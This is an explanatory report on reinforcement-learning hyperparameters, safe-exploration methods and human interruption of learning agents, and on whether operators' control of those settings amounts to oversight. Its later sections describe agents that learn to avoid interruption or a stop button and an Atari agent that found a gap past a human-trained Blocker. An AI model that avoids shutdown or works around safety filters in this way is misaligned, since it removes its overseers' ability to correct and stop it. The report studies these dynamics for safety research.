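# Exploration rate, learning rate and plasticity as means of operator control over learning agents

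## Background: the settings that govern how an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and information about its new situation. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train robots, programs that play board and video games, and, at scale since 2022, large language models.

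A few numbers, called hyperparameters or settings for short, govern how this learning proceeds. One determines how often the agent tries something other than the action it rates best, and another determines how much a single experience changes the agent. Ordinary training does not change these settings, so somebody has to choose them, usually the operator. The operator is the person or organisation that trains or runs the agent and is answerable for it. Readers need to know what each setting does to judge whether keeping control of the settings gives the operator control of the agent.

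### A robot and two routes

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels from a store room to a loading bay. At a junction it can turn into a long inner aisle, which always leads to a delivery and a reward of 6, or take a shorter route along the edge of the loading dock. Turning towards the edge earns no reward in itself and leads to a second choice. There the robot can drive straight on, deliver the parcel quickly and receive a reward of 10, or it can swerve, fall off the dock and receive −90.

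The junction and the edge are states. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a problem this small, the agent can keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry, Q(s, a), is a value estimate, the total reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The entries start as guesses. After each move the algorithm updates one entry, which also shifts the policy because the policy depends on the table. The loop of state, action, reward and update then repeats.

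Q-learning and Sarsa are the two classic rules for the update. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on human interruption of learning agents, give both in one notation, which in slightly simplified form looks like this:

| Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ] | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ] |

In both rules, s is the state, a the action the agent took in it, r the reward that followed, s′ the next state and a′ the action the agent takes in s′. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate among the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) and the discount factor γ (gamma) both lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less; for the robot it is 1. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. Both rules mix the old estimate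 with a new one, shown in square brackets, and differ only in the last term.

Because of that small difference, the same experience can push the same entry in opposite directions. Suppose α is 0.1, the table already holds the correct values for the edge (10 for straight on, −90 for swerving), and the entry for turning towards the dock is still 0. The robot turns towards the dock and then, trying an action at random, swerves. Q-learning changes the dock entry to 0.1 × 10 = 1, while Sarsa changes it to 0.1 × (−90) = −9.

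Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the robot actually does next. It therefore learns the value of one policy while the robot follows another, which is why researchers call it off-policy. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the action the robot actually took, even if that was a random swerve, and so learns the value of the robot's behaviour with exploration included.

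### Where the settings enter the loop

The exploration rate, ε (epsilon), is the probability that the agent picks an action at random from all those available. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Since the random pick can also land on the best-rated action, a robot with two actions and an ε of 0.1 takes the best-rated one 95% of the time. Without any exploration, a robot whose table starts at zero and which happens to try the aisle first would always take the aisle, because the aisle's entry would be positive and the dock's would still be zero. It would never discover the reward of 10.

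ε also changes the values an on-policy agent learns. At the edge the robot swerves with probability ε/2, so under Sarsa the dock route is worth 10(1 − ε/2) − 90(ε/2), or 10 − 50ε. At an ε of 0.1 that is 5, less than the aisle's 6, so the robot learns to prefer the aisle. It learns to prefer the dock when ε is below 0.08; at 0.02, for example, the dock route is worth 9. Under Q-learning the learned value of the dock route is 10 at every ε, so the robot always learns to prefer the dock, even though at an ε of 0.1 it falls off on about one in twenty visits to the edge. Orseau and Armstrong note that both rules lead to the optimal policy if exploration fades out slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, provided that the problem is finite, every state is reachable from every other, rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

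The learning rate sets how much each update changes the table. At zero the table never changes, and at one the latest experience replaces everything before it. A constant rate in between produces gradual forgetting. At 0.1, an experience loses nine tenths of its influence after 22 further updates of the same entry. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network instead. The network's behaviour depends on anything from thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. With a network, the learning rate is usually written η (eta) and sets how large a step the algorithm takes when it adjusts those weights at each update.

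Many methods for training networks do without value tables and adjust the policy directly, making rewarded actions more probable. Left to themselves, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), these methods tend to narrow the policy's choices, exploration dies away and training can settle too early on a mediocre solution. The survey traces this concern back to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. A common remedy is the entropy bonus. Policy entropy is a measure of how spread out the choices are:

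H = − Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, a robot that splits evenly between two routes has an entropy of 0.69, one that splits 95 to 5 has about 0.20, and one that always goes the same way has zero. The entropy bonus enters in the training objective. Instead of expected reward alone, the algorithm maximises expected reward plus β × H, where the coefficient β (beta) is the number the operator sets.

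If the robot's two routes are worth 10 and 6, the best policy under the new objective takes the better route 98% of the time when β is 1 and 73% of the time when β is 4. At the dock edge, where the gap between the actions is 100, the chance of swerving when β is 4 is about one in 70 billion. With an exploration rate, a random draw is as likely to land on a disastrous action as on a slightly inferior one. The calculation for β assumes that the agent already has the right values, and an agent that has never fallen off the dock has not learned that the gap there is large.

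### Plasticity and the learning rate

Plasticity is how readily a system's behaviour changes in response to new training. The word comes from neuroscience, where it refers to the capacity of experience to change neural circuits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it very generally as the degree to which what an agent observes can influence what it does. The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals the "empowerment" of its environment, meaning the environment's capacity to influence the agent. The operator is part of that environment. If an agent has no plasticity in this sense, nobody can correct it through anything it observes.

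An operator sets the learning rate directly but has to measure plasticity. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, give a network a new task and a fixed budget, such as a number of training steps, and measure the fraction of the avoidable error it removes. Suppose a network's error starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.1 within the budget, and the best any network of its design could do is 0.5. It has removed 0.9 of an avoidable 1.5, so its plasticity on that task is 0.6. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the whole initial error instead, which would give 0.45 for the same network, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

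A formula from Rosseau and colleagues shows how the two ideas relate. To a first approximation, one training step changes a network's outputs by

Δf = − η K g

where g describes the error (the direction in which the outputs would have to move to make it worse, hence the minus sign), η is the learning rate and K is a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The operator sets η. K depends on the network's architecture and on everything it has learned so far. If K is zero in some direction, no learning rate will produce a change there.

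Raising η only partly compensates for low responsiveness in K, because the most responsive direction limits the learning rate for all directions. If a network responds with strength 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a learning rate of 1 removes the error in the first direction in a single step, and any higher rate overshoots. At that same rate, the error in the second direction shrinks by 1% per step, so more than a third of it remains after a hundred steps.

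Learning rate and plasticity are not fully separate. Both papers define plasticity relative to a given update procedure, which includes the learning rate, so changing η can change a network's measured plasticity even when the network itself is unchanged. The state of the network can also affect the learning rate. Rosseau and colleagues point out that in some architectures, growing weights lower the effective learning rate while the nominal rate stays as the operator set it. This contributes to loss of plasticity, the term that *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) and other papers use for a network's declining ability to adapt after training on a sequence of tasks.

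### The same loop in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits this into the loop by treating the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model itself as the policy. The next state is the old text with the new token attached, so the only randomness is in the model's choices. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when a checking program or a second model trained on human preferences scores it. The prompt can also be treated as the state and the entire answer as a single action, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The prompt then corresponds to the junction in the robot example, and the possible answers correspond to the routes.

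The training process samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The learning rate does the same job as before. Instead of an exploration rate, the operator sets the sampling temperature τ (tau), which divides the model's internal scores for each token before they become probabilities. If one token scores 2 points above its only rival, the model picks it 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Temperature takes effect during sampling, whereas the entropy bonus works through the training objective, as it does for the robot. According to Yang and colleagues, the model's choices still collapse onto a few if the bonus's coefficient is too small, and its output becomes excessively random if the coefficient is too large.

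### When does holding a setting amount to oversight?

*Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey by Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) of methods for choosing settings by machine, describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the algorithm looks for the weights that earn the most reward under given settings. In the outer loop, a person or program chooses the settings and judges the resulting agent, possibly by a standard other than the reward. An operator who controls the settings acts in the outer loop, although some agents adjust settings of their own, which then become meta-parameters.

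An operator who occupies the outer loop has oversight only if they can notice when something is going wrong and correct it. Settings can help only with the correction, and some help more than others. To judge how much each one helps, this report uses five tests of its own, listed below, which do not come from the literature.

- Access: only the operator can change the setting. An agent that can write to its own configuration file fails this test, and so does a password that half the company knows.
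- Effect: changing the setting moves behaviour in a way the operator can predict. One trial is weak evidence of this. Parker-Holder and colleagues warn that results in reinforcement learning vary widely between runs of the same set-up, and that even a perfect set-up occasionally fails completely.
- Precision: the setting acts on the unwanted behaviour and not on everything the agent does.
- Reversibility: the operator can undo the change, including what the agent learned in the meantime. Restoring the old number does not by itself restore the old agent.
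- Robustness: the setting still works once the agent has adapted to it. Orseau and Armstrong give the worrying case, an agent that learns to disable its stop button because interruptions cost it reward.

A setting can meet each of these criteria to a different degree, and doing well on one does not make up for failing another. An operator who has exclusive access to a setting still has little control over the agent if changing that setting has no predictable effect.

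The speed limiter in a delivery van is an everyday example that passes all five. Only the fleet manager has the code to change the limit. A limit of 90 km/h stops the engine from driving the van any faster but doesn't affect driving below that speed. The manager can raise the limit again in minutes. A driver who has known about the limiter for years still cannot accelerate past the limit.

The trigger speed of a fixed roadside camera is a comparable setting. Only the police can change it, they can change it back, and it catches speeding drivers without affecting the rest. Traffic slows down in the first weeks. Then regular drivers learn where the camera is, brake just before it and speed up again after it. The police still have full control of the trigger speed, but it now affects how people drive on only a hundred metres of road.

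## Exploration rates and safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error sometimes does damage. Safe exploration means keeping the agent within given safety limits while it learns, not only afterwards. Most research on safe exploration gives the operator something other than the exploration rate ε to set. ε fixes how often the agent acts at random, which is less closely linked to accidents than it seems.

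### Walking along a cliff

A problem in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* shows how ε creates risk. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Every ordinary step loses the agent 1 point, while a step onto the cliff loses it 100 and sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, and a route one row further up takes 15.

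Suppose the agent already knows the shortest route and follows it with an ε of 0.1. One step in ten is then a random pick, and one random pick in four is "down", so each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of a fall. The chance of at least one fall in ten such steps is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With an ε of 0.01, the chance is 0.25% per step and about 2.5% for the ten steps. Over 500 walks, the agent would fall on about 110 with the higher ε and about 12 with the lower.

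Q-learning and Sarsa differ here as they did with the robot at the dock. The Q-learning agent learns to walk along the edge, where it keeps falling as long as ε stays at 0.1. The Sarsa agent learns to walk further from the cliff, which takes more steps but loses fewer points per walk during learning. If ε shrinks gradually towards zero, both agents end up walking along the edge.

As a result, an operator who lowers ε to reduce falls can cause more of them. At an ε of 0.01, a Sarsa agent that walks along the edge loses about 2.7 points per walk to falls and repeated steps. The edge saves only 2 points compared with the next row, so a fully trained agent avoids it. About 0.3% of its walks end in a fall, nearly all of them at the starting square, where a random step to the right leads over the cliff. If the operator halves ε to 0.005, an agent on the edge loses only 1.3 points to falls and repeated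 steps. The trained agent therefore moves to the edge, and about 1.4% of its walks end in a fall, about five times the earlier rate.

Engineers often start with a high ε and lower it during training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small safety tests from DeepMind, includes an example. A robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which would destroy it. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water square. The researchers trained two standard agents for a million steps each. For Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of Q-learning, ε fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps, which works out at about 455,000 random moves. The other agent, A2C, has an entropy bonus instead of an ε.

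Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. They had the distance reading throughout training, but neither algorithm could treat it as a limit. An operator who looked only at the trained Rainbow agent, with ε at its final 0.01, would see a robot that crosses the island competently. The simulation restored the robot after each drowning, but the same training run with physical robots would have destroyed more than a hundred of them.

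### Why a lower exploration rate is not enough

On the cliff edge, one random pick in four leads to a fall, whatever the value of ε. Suppose an operator will accept a 1% chance of any fall in 1,000 walks along the edge. Those walks include 10,000 steps beside the cliff, so the chance of a fall per step can be at most one in a million, and ε at most 0.000004. At that setting, the chance that the agent makes any random pick beside the cliff in all 1,000 walks is only 4%. The operator has made the agent safe by almost eliminating exploration, including the three random picks in four that would have done no harm.

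An agent that does not explore keeps its existing behaviour, which may not be the safest available. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. Each route has a cost, which is a count of harm separate from the reward, and the limit is 5. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but this rises to 20 if a guard is present. A guard is present in 15% of runs, so the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit. The aim was to train agents that respect the limit in bad runs too, and only the long route does so.

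A standard cautious algorithm found the long route in 60% of its training runs, and in 30% when the researchers reduced the guard's probability to 10%. The agent could get stuck taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated how bad the long route was and explored too little to correct the error. Their own algorithm, ORAC, is just as cautious about bad outcomes, but during training it favours actions that might turn out better than the agent currently estimates. It found the long route in 100% and 80% of runs, respectively. This is indirect evidence about ε, because the standard agent's caution came from its training objective and not from a low ε. Still, the agent failed because it explored too little, and lowering ε would not have helped.

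Operators therefore need a way to distinguish dangerous exploration from harmless exploration. Researchers have tried penalizing harm, blocking individual actions, and confining the agent to states they have reason to think are safe.

### A budget for harm

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a cost for each harmful event. The task becomes

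maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_r(π) the total reward it earns on average, J_c(π) the total cost it incurs on average, and d the budget. The operator decides what counts as a cost and sets d. A budget of 0.1 collisions per run, for example, allows one collision in ten runs.

Most algorithms turn this into a problem without a constraint by charging the agent for harm. They maximise

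J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where λ (lambda), the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it as training proceeds. In its simplest form the adjustment is

λ ← max(0, λ + κ (J_c(π) − d))

with κ (kappa) as the step size. When the agent exceeds its budget the price goes up, and when it stays below the budget the price comes down. The operator may choose the starting value and the step size, but during training λ belongs to the algorithm.

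For example, suppose a short route earns 10 points with an average of 0.3 collisions, and a long route earns 6 points with 0.05. The budget is 0.1 collisions, λ starts at zero, κ is 10, and in each round the agent takes the route that scores higher at the current λ. It starts on the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.2, so λ rises by 2 each round. After eight rounds λ is 16, both routes are worth 5.2, and the agent is about to switch. On the long route it stays under budget, so λ falls by 0.5 per round until the short route scores higher again. In the long run the agent takes the short route one round in five, which gives an average of exactly 0.1 collisions, as the operator asked. But it exceeds the budget in each of the first eight rounds and again every time it returns to the short route.

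With neural networks, even the average cost can exceed the budget. McCarthy and colleagues trained a standard multiplier algorithm on two simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 10 per run. After five million steps, its average cost was 15.5 on one task and 19.7 on the other. Their own algorithm, ORAC, did much better when they applied the budget to the average of the worst half of runs instead of all runs. It scored 8.9 and 9.6 on that stricter measure. When they tightened the measure to the worst quarter, ORAC just met the budget on the easier task, with 10.0, but exceeded it on the harder one, with 12.7. They say that ORAC aims to produce a safe agent by the end of training and doesn't guarantee safety before then.

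*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harm an agent does while it is learning. Before each update, the method computes a slightly worse version of the current policy, then updates the current policy in the direction that would improve the worse one. This gives more weight to rare bad experiences than to rare good ones. Under the paper's formula for a simple bell-shaped policy, with the strength of the adjustment set to 0.005, a harmful action three standard deviations from the policy's average changes the policy about 30% more than it would in ordinary training. An equally unusual action that turned out well changes it about 24% less.

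Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing algorithms on four simulated tasks and found that it improved safety, performance or both. It provides no guarantee, and the operator has to find the adjustment strength by trial. In the paper's analysis, a fixed strength corresponds to increasing pessimism as data accumulate, so the agent becomes more cautious even if the operator doesn't change the setting. At a strength of 0.005, the agent in effect prepares for the worst 16% of cases after 100 independent observations, and for the worst 0.08% after 1,000.

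### Blocking individual actions

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action the agent proposes and either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. On the cliff grid, a filter needs only 11 rules, which block steps down from the ten squares above the cliff and the step right from the start. With those rules in place, the agent cannot fall even at an ε of 1. Unlike ε, the filter can block specific actions in specific squares, so the operator can let the agent explore as much as it likes everywhere else.

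McCarthy and colleagues point out that methods of this kind rely on strong assumptions, such as prior knowledge of how the environment works or access to a policy that is already safe. They can also make exploration too cautious in complicated environments. A human observer can often recognise danger without being able to write down rules for it, so a human could filter the agent's actions instead.

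Saunders, Sastry and colleagues did so in *Trial without Error* (2017), with agents learning to play three Atari games. They first defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. They deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can still avert at the last moment.

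One of the researchers then watched every frame for about four and a half hours as a new agent started to play the game at reduced speed. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold low enough that it would block some harmless actions rather than miss a dangerous one. The Blocker supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

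In Pong and Space Invaders the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without supervision caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker's training data included nothing similar, so it did not react, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames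 and trained it again. This reduced the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without supervision. The agent found the gap without intending to deceive the Blocker, because random exploration over millions of frames amounts to a search for gaps, and the reward reinforces the use of any that the agent finds.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues let some agents go on without a Blocker after the human phase and only penalised them for catastrophes. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. To find out why, the researchers took their supervised Pong agent and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe per game under four conditions:

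| | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Turning exploration down to zero while the agent was still learning increased the number of attempted catastrophes, which suggests that random choices were not the cause. Setting the learning rate to zero reduced the attempts. The researchers concluded that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer gathered experience of it, and further training overwrote the lesson until the agent tried the zone again.

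The main obstacle to human supervision is the labour it requires. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed by multiplying the seconds per decision, the number of frames the human must watch for each catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The human had to watch only 166 frames per catastrophe because the untrained agent headed for the forbidden zone so often. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, that number rose to about 100,000. Training the same Blocker would have taken 110 days of watching if the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimate a year or more.

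Human supervision of this sort thus takes more human time as the agent gets safer. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports a later experiment in which a human overseer watched for only three to five hours per task. The researchers kept the time down partly by making the agents less safe. They withheld the penalties for hitting obstacles, so that the agents would not learn to avoid them too soon, and started some runs right next to an obstacle. This is a sensible way to save time in a simulation, but an operator would be unlikely to do the same with a vehicle on a public road.

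### Expanding a safe area

Another approach starts from a small area that the operator knows to be safe and lets the agent extend it. Many of these methods use Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that estimates an unknown quantity at every point from a few measurements and gives a margin of error for each estimate. The agent may enter a place only if even the pessimistic end of the margin counts as safe. Each visit produces new measurements, which shrink the margins nearby, so more places qualify. The drawback is that computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

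Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, so that each new measurement takes the same short time to process however many came before. Their method, CoLSafe-MDP, gives every place s a safety value g(s), which must never fall below a threshold h. A place qualifies as safe if, for some place s′ already in the safe area,

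l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the pessimistic estimate of the safety value at s′, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. If l(s′) is 0.2 above the threshold and L is 0.08, then everything within a distance of 2.5 from s′ counts as safe. The agent must also be able to reach the new place and return without leaving the safe area. It goes to the points on the border where it is least certain, and starts collecting rewards only when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

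Murali and colleagues prove that, with a probability the operator chooses, such as 95%, the agent stays above the threshold at every step. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average harm. It requires that the starting area is safe, the agent knows exactly where each move will take it, the random errors in its measurements are not too extreme, and L is correct. If the operator sets L too low, the agent will classify unsafe places as safe, and the proof no longer applies.

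CoLSafe-MDP was tested in simulation on a map of Martian terrain, where slopes of more than 29 degrees, about a sixth of the map, counted as unsafe. It had no violations, while the Gaussian-process method it was compared with had one. CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for the other method, but it needed more steps to extend the safe area. The simulated rover always went exactly where the algorithm sent it, which a real rover on loose ground would not.

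### Two methods on a real race car

Most machines are harder to describe than a grid map. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that the operator already has, perhaps from a simulator or old records. This policy may perform poorly, but it must stay within the budget. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent explore and hands control to the cautious policy when the agent risks exceeding the budget.

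Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the current run so far to a forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious policy controls the machine from then on. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the agent may take an action with a forecast of 3, but not one with a forecast of 5. The forecast comes from a model of the machine that SOOPER learns from its data, and SOOPER raises the forecast wherever the model is uncertain. The cautious policy therefore takes over early in unfamiliar situations. As data come in, the added amount shrinks and the agent has more freedom to act.

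The agent does its risky experimenting inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of the reward that policy would have gone on to collect. The agent can do better only by finding a more rewarding course that does not trigger the handover. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations keeps it from settling on a course too early.

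Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the budget in every round of training and the agent's performance approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the machine's behaviour changes smoothly at a known maximum rate, and that the true behaviour always lies within the model's stated margin of error. It also assumes that the cautious policy is safe for every way the machine could behave, given what the operator initially knows.

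In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy on a machine that behaved somewhat differently from the one the agent then controlled. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five. They then ran it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a spot behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. In five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit, and the car eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. For these tests, the researchers used a group of neural networks as the model and took the disagreement between them as the margin of error. This margin is a workable estimate, but the true behaviour is not guaranteed to lie within it. The results therefore support the method but do not show that the theorem covers the car.

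*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same university and some of the same researchers, presents SBSRL, an algorithm that checks safety before the run starts. It draws several models of the machine, all compatible with what the operator knows. A policy may run only if its average cost in every model is below the budget by at least a margin that allows for the gap between the closest model and reality. That margin grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length quadruples the margin.

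SBSRL requires each run to be expected to yield a minimum amount of new information, rather than giving the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. If the most rewarding policy already meets the minimum, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, little is left to learn and exploration stops. This minimum is the closest thing in these methods to an exploration rate, but unlike ε, it takes into account whether the agent is likely to learn anything.

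The safety guarantee for SBSRL again holds with high probability in every round, and again assumes bell-curve disturbances, a known limit on how far the real machine departs from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe from the outset. It also requires enough sampled models, and each variable that describes the machine multiplies the number needed. If each variable only tripled it, the 45 measurements that the algorithm used on the race car would require about 10²¹ models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

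In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every round. A variant that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks, which shows that disagreement between the models helps identify danger. On the race car, SBSRL stayed within its budget in three repetitions, while a variant that relied on the average prediction led to higher costs during training.

### What the operator actually sets

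The operator chooses a number in all these methods, but what the number controls varies by method, and much of the protection comes from other things the operator must supply.

| Method | Operator supplies | Algorithm decides | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate | ε | which action counts as best | no limit on harm |
| Multiplier | definition of cost, budget d | the price of harm, λ | no guarantee |
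| Blocker (Saunders and colleagues) | hours of human decisions, blocking threshold | what counts as similar to a blocked action | no catastrophes in two games, some in the third |
| CoLSafe-MDP | safe starting area, map of moves, L, threshold h | how far the safe area extends | every step, with chosen probability |
| SOOPER | definition of cost, d, cautious policy | when the cautious policy takes over | average cost per round, with high probability |
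| SBSRL | definition of cost, d, initial model and its possible error, minimum of new information | which policy to run | average cost per round, with high probability |

The budget d has an important advantage over ε as a setting because it is defined in terms of harm. An operator can explain to a regulator or an insurer what 0.1 collisions per run means, but can't explain an ε of 0.1 without knowing where the hazards are. If the algorithm uses only a multiplier to enforce d, however, it may not stay within the budget. SOOPER and SBSRL can enforce the budget, but not at arbitrarily low values. An operator whose cautious policy causes one collision in twenty runs cannot set a budget of one in a thousand, because SOOPER would have no policy safe enough to fall back on.

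A budget also covers only the harm that the operator has thought to count. In the race-car experiment of Vignola and colleagues, the budget counted the energy the car lost in collisions, so passing a tyre by a millimetre used none of it. And because d limits an average, a policy that causes one very bad crash can satisfy it as easily as one that causes many light bumps. CoLSafe-MDP avoids this problem with averages by checking every step, but it needs a complete map of where each move leads.

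In the methods with proofs, the operator therefore has influence mostly by choosing the cautious policy, the starting area and the assumed rate L in advance. These are harder to get right than a single setting, and a mistake in them does not show up in the budget d. An operator with sole access to the budget can still lose control of the harm if the cautious policy was never safe on the real machine.

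Methods that overrule the agent also change what it learns. SOOPER trains its agent to find courses of action on which the cautious policy does not take over, and relies on its forecasts to ensure that these are safe. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, found an unsafe way past its Blocker.

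## How agents adapt to interruption and to a changed exploration rate

When an operator stops or overrides an agent during training, the agent keeps learning. It may learn to carry on with its task as if it had not been interrupted, or to avoid the places where operators intervene. What it learns depends on the update rule and on how the software records the intervention. Theoretical guarantees of good behaviour also depend on the exploration rate.

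### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each outing counts as one job, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function was correct and the human did nothing wrong, but the robot learned from the shutdowns as if they were part of the task.

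Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is an obvious remedy, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They propose to leave the agent's observations alone and temporarily replace its behaviour. Their interruption scheme has three parts. The function I(s) gives the probability that situation s calls for an interruption, for instance because the robot is on the verge of a cliff or a human has sent a signal. The substitute policy π_INT, such as stopping all motion, determines what the agent does while interrupted. The number θ (theta) is the probability that the interruption takes effect. Together they turn any policy π into an interruptible one:

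INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

θ describes the agent and not the human. It is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, so at a θ of 0.9 the agent ignores one press in ten. This is an odd property for an emergency stop. The reason for it is that an agent which always has to stop at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start low and require it to rise towards 1.

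"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This has to hold for every rule I that determines when to interrupt and every substitute policy, with some suitable schedule for θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect.

A two-state example shows how an agent can fail to meet the definition. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 again, but with probability θ the operator interrupts and forces b, which earns nothing there. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b is worth 1.8. With a θ of 0.5, always taking a is worth at most

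1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the next reward, which the interruptions halve and the discount factor halves again. All later rewards together can add no more than 0.5. An agent that maximises its reward under these conditions therefore stays in state 1, where it gets 1.8 and nobody interrupts it. If θ rises to 1, the upper limit for a falls to 1.5, so a more reliable button gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid it.

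### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning is off-policy, so an interruption affects which table entry the algorithm updates next, but not the value it moves that entry towards. In the two-state example, the estimates for state 1 approach 2 for action a and 1.9 for action b at every θ. The agent keeps going to state 2, where the operator keeps interrupting it.

Sarsa uses the action the agent took, which during an interruption is the forced one. Its estimate for moving to state 2 therefore includes the effect of interruptions, and at a θ of 0.5 or more it learns to stay in state 1. Sarsa kept the parcel robot away from the dock edge in the same way.

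Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses a next action newly drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. The estimates in this "Safe Sarsa" still reflect the agent's exploration but no longer reflect the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the algorithm is safely interruptible.

Because of this indifference, stopping a safely interruptible agent doesn't teach it anything. A warehouse robot trained with Q-learning keeps going out in the rain, and a human has to fetch it every time. To change the robot's habits, the operator has to change the reward.

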